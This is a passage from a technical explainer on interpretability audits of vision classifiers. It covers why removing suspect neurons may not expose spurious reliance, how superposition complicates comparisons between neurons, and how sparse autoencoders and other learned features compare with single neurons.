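| VOLO-D5 | 87.1% | 87.1% | 0.882 | 0.907 |
| EVA-G/14 CLIP | 89.8% | 89.8% | 0.919 | 0.925 |

With SpuFix, the robust ResNet50 put 36% fewer pairs in the wrong order, compared with 8% fewer for ConvNeXt-L and 7% fewer for EVA. Part of the difference may arise because Neuhaus and colleagues chose the photographs from those that most strongly activated the spurious combinations in the robust ResNet50, the same combinations that SpuFix suppresses in that network. In the other networks, SpuFix barely reduces accuracy, but most of the errors remain.

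### Why removal can fail

Removing a suspect neuron may not remove the reliance, and the simplest reason is that another neuron responds to the same feature. Suppose a photograph of a broom has a watermark, and two watermark neurons each add 5 to the "carton" score. The broom gives "broom" a score of 4, and nothing else in the picture suggests a carton. Removing one watermark neuron still leaves "carton" ahead, 5 to 4.

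| Neurons removed | Carton score | Broom score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 4 | Carton |
| First only | 5 | 4 | Carton |
| Second only | 5 | 4 | Carton |
| Both | 0 | 4 | Broom |

Someone who removed one neuron at a time and counted changed predictions would conclude that neither matters. The effect would show in the scores here, unlike in the earlier example of two graffiti features. An auditor could remove groups of neurons instead, but 20 suspects can form more than a million groups. Functional distances help narrow down which groups to try, because a neuron's close neighbours are the most likely to be copies of it. In ResNet18, for example, it would make sense to remove all seven neurons in the watermark cluster together.

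Later parts of a network can also offset a removal. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) describes this in language models, where some components counteract an earlier one and do so less once it is removed. If a neuron adds 5 to a score and a later neuron responds to it by subtracting 4, deleting the first neuron also stops the subtraction, so the score falls by only 1.

A suspect neuron may also serve a legitimate purpose. Le and colleagues trained on/off switches for the skin classifier's connections, using data that excluded benign pictures with patches, to switch off the connections needed only for patches. The accuracy gap between malignant pictures with and without a patch shrank from 20 points to about 4. But accuracy on malignant pictures without a patch fell from 57% to 49%, so the removed connections had apparently also helped recognise malignant lesions.

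Even a neuron that responds only to the patch can be useful. Suppose neuron $a$ responds to both lesions and patches, and neuron $b$ only to patches:

$$a = \text{lesion} + \text{patch}, \qquad b = \text{patch}$$

A last layer that computes $a - b$ responds only to the lesion. If an auditor deletes $b$ because it detects only the patch, the score becomes $a$ and starts to depend on the patch. This subtraction could be why retraining the last layer helped so much while the average spurious score hardly changed.

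Finally, the neuron may be mislabeled, or labeled correctly but irrelevant to the output. *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (2026) identifies 36 neurons that respond selectively to speckle, a grainy noise, in a network that reconstructs images. Setting those neurons to the activations they have on clean images did not improve the reconstruction, so the neurons that best detect a disturbance are not necessarily the ones through which it degrades the output.

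### When removal changes nothing

In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) found an attention head (one of several that work in parallel in each layer) that concentrated on the corner where hospitals print text on 62% of 200 chest X-rays. When they replaced the corner with realistic tissue, the head's attention to it fell in 79% of the X-rays.

They then removed the head from a version of the network trained to diagnose chest X-rays. Predictions changed for 4.9% of the pictures on which the head concentrated on the corner and 5.2% of the others. When they also removed two more suspect heads, predictions changed for 9.8% and 11.7%, respectively. Neither difference between the two groups of pictures was significant.

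Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that other parts of the network must also carry the text. That is possible, but a classifier that ignores the text when making a diagnosis would give the same result. They argue that removing three heads rules this out, because the heads demonstrably respond to the text. That response shows that the heads represent the text, but not that the diagnosis relies on it. Erasing the text and checking whether the diagnosis changes would test this. They had already made the edited pictures, but used them only to measure the head's attention.

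### A more convincing test

Changing the picture and removing the neurons answer different questions, so a good test combines them. Let $\Delta$ be the average change in the class score after adding a watermark, and $\Delta_{\text{held}}$ the change while holding the suspect neurons at their earlier activations. The share of the effect that passes through those neurons is

$$1 - \frac{\Delta_{\text{held}}}{\Delta}.$$

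In the broom example, the watermark raises the carton score by 10. Holding one neuron reduces the change to 5, so the share removed is 50%, and holding both reduces it to 0, so the share removed is 100%. If $\Delta$ is close to zero on every picture, the network does not rely on the watermark, however many neurons detect it.

The test should also include removing random neurons for comparison. In a video model, *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that removing the 50 features with the largest weights cut accuracy from 19.1% to 16.3%, while removing 50 random ones left it at 19.2%. But removing random neurons may have little effect because they are inactive, as the "fishing" neurons probably were. A fairer comparison would use neurons with activity and outgoing weights similar to those of the suspect neurons.

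Edits to pictures need controls too. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) blurs the region linked to a feature and, separately, a random region of the same picture, to distinguish the effect of losing that feature from the effect of blurring in general. The pictures used to test the removal should also differ from those used to choose the neurons, which would have made the watermark and SpuFix results easier to interpret.

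Worst-group accuracy can improve at the expense of other groups, so *Inference Dynamics* (2026) also reports accuracy on pictures where the spurious feature agrees with the label, such as waterbirds on water. That accuracy can fall without the network getting worse at recognizing objects. Neuhaus and colleagues found that some of the robust ResNet50's new errors came from classes such as "puck", where the cropped test photograph often doesn't show the object. The network had classified those pictures correctly only because of the surroundings.

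## Are single neurons the right units to compare?

Deleting a neuron that responds to both watermarks and fur removes both responses, even if only one is unwanted. Comparing such polysemantic neurons has a similar weakness, because a single distance between two neurons doesn't show which features they share. Some researchers therefore prefer units that combine several neurons.

### Three features in two neurons

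Suppose neuron A responds to cats and cars, and neuron B responds to cars and text. Each feature adds 4 to the activation of any neuron that responds to it:

| Picture shows | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 4 | 0 |
| Car | 4 | 4 |
| Text | 0 | 4 |
| Cat and text | 4 | 4 |

An activation of 4 in neuron A could mean a cat or a car, but the activations of neurons A and B together usually show which it is. The next layer could detect cats with $\max(0, A-B)$, text with $\max(0, B-A)$ and cars with $\max(0, A+B-4)$, so two neurons store three features. Researchers call it superposition when a layer stores more features than it has neurons. Some neurons then have to respond to more than one feature.

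In the last row of the table, a cat next to some text gives the next layer the same input as a car. This matters little if the features are rare. If each feature appears independently in 1% of pictures, only about 1% of the pictures that give both neurons an activation of 4 show a cat with text instead of a car.

The Pearson correlation between A and B is 0.5, which is too low for pictures of cars, where they respond identically, and too high for cats and text, where only one of them responds. The Extreme-Activation (EA) distance has the same problem. If half of each neuron's top images show cars, the vectors are $(4, 2)$ and $(2, 4)$, and the distance is 0.32. The distance would be the same if each neuron responded at half strength to all of the other's top images. Bykov and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

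A slight preference can also change the distance greatly. If A responds a little more strongly to cats than to cars, and B a little more strongly to text than to cars, A's top images will show almost only cats and B's almost only text. The distance is then about 0.71, the same as for unrelated neurons. If both neurons slightly prefer cars, the distance is close to 0.

Real networks contain such neurons. In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) measured how each neuron in a CLIP vision transformer affects the output through later attention layers, then described that effect with a short list of texts. One neuron's list included a stretch limousine, a pinstriped suit and the neck folds of a Bullmastiff. They also fooled CLIP by generating pictures of concepts that share neurons with the wrong class.

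This suggests another reason why a classifier might respond to something irrelevant. Two features may share a neuron because the layer has more features to represent than neurons, even if the features never appear together in the training pictures. If an auditor found the link and searched the training set for a watermark or background to explain it, they would find nothing.

### Principal components and clusters

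One option is to replace neurons with the weighted sums found by principal component analysis (PCA). *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) compares the two in AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier. In its first fully connected layer, capturing 80% of the variance took 42 components but 2,782 neurons. In most layers, removing the highest-variance components also reduced accuracy more than removing the highest-variance neurons.

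Both comparisons favour components from the start. PCA finds the sums that capture the most variance, so no selection of neurons could capture more. Removing a high-variance component also takes away more of the layer's activity than removing a neuron does. The size of the gap still shows how much the neurons in that layer overlap.

The user study compared components and neurons more fairly. Dey and colleagues made rows of images that ran from one end of a component's or neuron's range to the other. They showed 22 participants each row twice, once in order and once shuffled, and asked which version changed coherently from left to right. On average, participants did better with components than with neurons in every layer, especially the second convolutional layer and the first two fully connected ones.

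But a row can change smoothly without representing just one feature. In the example with neurons A and B, the first component is proportional to $A+B$, which responds to all three features and most strongly to cars. The second is proportional to $A-B$, which has cats at one end, text at the other and cars in the middle. A participant might well recognise the correct order, even though neither component isolates one feature. PCA can't undo superposition, because it never produces more components than there are neurons.

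Principal components must also be perpendicular to one another, but features need not be. In an earlier test, *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) built 28 artificial edge filters that varied in frequency, angle and phase (whether an edge runs from dark to light or light to dark). PCA recovered frequency and phase but missed angle. Independent component analysis, which doesn't require perpendicular directions, recovered all three.

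Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, tried clustering instead. They listed each picture's activations in one layer, grouped similar lists using a standard method called K-means, and used the centre of each group as a direction. They scored each direction and neuron by how similar the five pictures that activated it most were, using a program that imitates human judgements of similarity.

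In an early layer of a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10, the K-means directions scored higher than the 256 neurons, principal components and the features from a sparse autoencoder. Klindt and colleagues could test only an early layer, because the scoring program agreed moderately with people there (AUC up to 0.71) and less in later layers. K-means may also have had an advantage, because it groups pictures that activate one network similarly, and the score is high for pictures that activate another network similarly. The improvement over neurons was largest when the researchers measured similarity by colour, and smaller when they used object categories.

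### Sparse autoencoders

Unlike PCA, a sparse autoencoder can have more features than the layer has neurons, with only a few active at a time. One common version works in two steps:

$$z = \text{top}_k(Wh+b), \qquad \hat h = c + \sum_j z_j d_j$$

Here $h$ is the list of the layer's activations and $z$ is the list of feature activations. The function $\text{top}_k$ keeps the $k$ highest values and sets the rest to zero. Each feature $j$ has a direction $d_j$, which gives the feature's contribution to each neuron. Training adjusts $W$, $b$, $c$ and the directions to make the reconstruction $\hat h$ as close to $h$ as possible.

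In the example, the directions would be $(1,0)$ for cats, $(1,1)$ for cars and $(0,1)$ for text. A picture of a car gives the activations $(4,4)$, which equal four times the car direction, but also four times the cat direction plus four times the text direction. An autoencoder with $k=1$ can use only one feature, so it has to use the car direction. This is correct for nearly every picture with these activations, except the rare one that shows a cat and text.

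Zhou and colleagues trained a variant called a transcoder on a 768-channel layer of DINOv3, using a million ImageNet pictures. The transcoder had more than 9,800 features and kept 64 of them active at a time. They also examined one neuron in DINOv3 for which the four most strongly activating photographs had little in common. Three methods of generating images for that neuron gave very different results, which they interpret as a sign of superposition.

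One neuron can't show how common this is, so they compared 100 neurons with 100 learned features. They generated four images for each and had GPT-5.4, a language model that accepts images, rate from 1 to 4 how clearly the images shared a concept. The average was 2.24 for neurons and 2.90 for features, and 28% of the neurons scored above 2.5, compared with 74% of the features. The difference is large, but it comes from a single automated rater. The selection may also have favored the features. The neurons were a random sample, but the features may be the same 100 as in the main study, which used features with high activations. GPT-5.4 gave the same average score in both cases.

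In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment with human participants. They used non-negative matrix factorisation, which also describes activations as sums of learned directions, but without negative numbers. For each of 80 neurons in a network, they took the 300 pictures that activated it most and split the whole layer's activations on those pictures into ten parts. They kept the part that was most often the strongest.

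Participants saw nine pictures that strongly activated a neuron or a learned part, and nine that activated it weakly. They then chose which of two new pictures belonged with the first nine. In the first experiment, a participant could sometimes succeed just by noticing, for example, that none of the first nine showed a monkey. For the other two, Colin and colleagues matched the classes of the weakly activating pictures to those of the strongly activating ones as closely as they could. These are the shares of correct answers, where guessing would give 50%:

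| Network | Classes matched? | Neurons | Learned parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | No | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50 | Yes | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16 | Yes | 77.1% | 81.5% |

All three differences were significant. The learned parts influenced the class scores at least as much as the neurons did, so they were not clearer merely because they had little effect on the network's output. But participants also did much better than chance with neurons. Colin and colleagues kept only one of the ten parts for each neuron, so the result shows that a neuron's main meaning is clearer in isolation, though the other nine parts might be harder to recognise.

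The choice of unit also changed which network seemed easier to interpret. ResNet50 did better than VGG16 with learned parts, but there was no significant difference with neurons. Colin and colleagues think superposition explains this, because ResNet50's parts were spread over more neurons. ResNet50 averaged 0.40 and VGG16 0.45 on a scale where 1 means a part lies entirely in one neuron and 0 means it is spread evenly over the whole layer. In a layer of 256 neurons, those scores would correspond to parts spread evenly over about 100 and 86 neurons.

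### When does a neuron carry one feature?

Zhou and Klindt prove that the best network gives each feature its own neuron if the layer has exactly as many neurons as features, neither features nor activations can be negative, training favours small activations, and the features vary in a suitable way between classes. In simulations, networks learned single-feature neurons only when both the features and the activations were non-negative. Otherwise the neurons carried mixtures of features, although weighted sums of their activations could still recover every feature.

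Other conditions apply when there are more features than neurons. Suppose the class labels depend only on certain weighted sums of the features, and the layer has enough neurons to carry those sums. The features are then recoverable if at most $k$ are present at once and no combination of $2k$ or fewer cancels out in the neurons. In the example, cat plus text minus car cancels out:

$$(1,0)+(0,1)-(1,1)=(0,0)$$

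That takes three features, so the condition holds for $k=1$ but fails for $k=2$. Recovery works when each picture contains one feature and can fail when a picture contains two, as in the table.

This gives sparse autoencoders a theoretical justification, but only if the layer is wide enough. Zhou and Klindt prove that when the labels depend on more independent sums than the layer has neurons, the best network generally distorts the features instead of storing them as straight directions. In their test with labels that depended on eight sums, a nonlinear network always did better than a linear one when the layer had fewer than eight neurons. A sparse autoencoder builds everything from straight directions, so the justification doesn't cover layers that are too narrow.

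### The case for neurons

Comparing neurons requires no second model, and their activations are the values the network uses. Zhou and colleagues trained their transcoder until it explained 85% of the variance, and the 15% it leaves out could easily include a rare spurious feature. If a watermark appears on 0.1% of pictures and raises a neuron's activation by 4 standard deviations, it accounts for only about 1.6% of that neuron's variance, so leaving it out would hardly affect the reconstruction.

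Another reason to expect neurons to be more meaningful than arbitrary directions is that many networks apply a threshold to each neuron separately, replacing negative values with zero. Suppose two neurons have values of $(3,-1)$ before the threshold. Their sum is 2, but afterwards the values are $(3,0)$ and the sum is 3. If the values were $(1,1)$, the sum would be 2 both before and after. A neuron's value before the threshold is therefore enough to calculate its value afterwards, but the same isn't true of a sum. Klindt and colleagues cite this as a common explanation for why some neurons are interpretable. The explanation applies less well to a transformer's residual stream, where layers add their results together without a threshold on each number.

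*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) tested whether interpretability is a property of a layer as a whole. It randomly rotated the axes of the 256 neurons in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that each new unit was a mixture of neurons. The units matched fewer visual concepts as the rotation increased. A rotation keeps all the information in the layer, so the number of concepts should have stayed about the same if interpretability were a property of the whole layer. The result shows that neurons are more interpretable than random directions, but the learned directions of Klindt and Colin could be more interpretable than neurons.

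Gandelsman and colleagues provide a different argument. They could approximate each neuron's effect on CLIP's output, along the path they measured, by a single direction with almost no loss of accuracy. Even if a neuron responds to several things, such as limousines and pinstriped suits, it pushes the output in roughly the same direction for each.

For class outputs, a mixture of features can be the fault an auditor is looking for. ResNet18's "broom" output responds to both brooms and watermarks. Splitting it into separate broom and watermark features would make each easier to name, but the fault is that the network adds them into one score.

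### Separating a neuron's meanings

Another option is to keep the neurons and describe each one in more detail. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, so neuron A would be "4 × cat + 4 × car". It includes weaker responses because a neuron's influence on the output is spread fairly evenly across all inputs. Gandelsman and colleagues found instead that a CLIP neuron has a significant effect on less than 2% of pictures. They measured only one route to the output, so the two findings may be compatible, but an auditor shouldn't assume that either applies to every network.

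The same idea could improve EA distance. One could sort neuron A's top images into cats and cars, and B's into cars and text, then compare the groups instead of averaging over all the images. Both neurons average 4 on A's pictures of cars, but on its pictures of cats, A averages 4 and B averages 0. Unlike the single distance of 0.32, this comparison shows what the neurons do and don't share. It works only if the top images include every important meaning, and a neuron that responds slightly more to cats than to cars might have no cars among its top images.

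### Comparing learned features

A learned feature has an activation for every picture, so one can calculate the same distances for features as for neurons. But the results need different treatment, because most features are inactive most of the time. If a feature is active on one picture in 10,000, about 95% of blocks of 500 pictures contain none that activate it. Every picture in such a block has an activation of zero, so the choice of "top" picture is arbitrary. EA distance would then mostly compare responses to irrelevant pictures, unless it is restricted to pictures on which the feature is active.

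Top images can be misleading for learned features too. Zhou and colleagues show a feature that responds most strongly to tennis balls. At lower activations, the generated pictures show green courts and white lines, often with no clear ball. The feature therefore responds to a background as well as an object, which its top images alone would not reveal. The background could matter more to someone looking for spurious correlations.

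Sparsity can also hide relations. An autoencoder might learn one feature for watermarks on light backgrounds and another for watermarks on dark ones. If the two were never active together, they would appear unrelated under a functional distance. Comparing their directions $d_j$ might reveal the connection, but directions can also be similar because there are more features than neurons. In the example, the car direction is 45 degrees from both the cat and text directions only because three features have to fit into two neurons. A cluster of similar directions is therefore not necessarily a group of related features.

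Outliers may also become harder to find. If an autoencoder places nearly all features about 0.71 apart, a watermark feature at that distance would not stand out, and the Local Outlier Factor would give every feature a score close to 1.

Finally, the features may depend on the autoencoder's training. A trained classifier's neurons are fixed, but two autoencoders that start from different random weights may divide the same activations differently. One might learn a single watermark feature where the other learns two. Colin and colleagues chose matrix factorisation partly because sparse autoencoders are sensitive to their training settings. An auditor could train two autoencoders on the same layer and match their features by correlation, as researchers have done for neurons in separately trained networks. A suspicious link between two features that appears in only one run may come from the autoencoder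 rather than the classifier.
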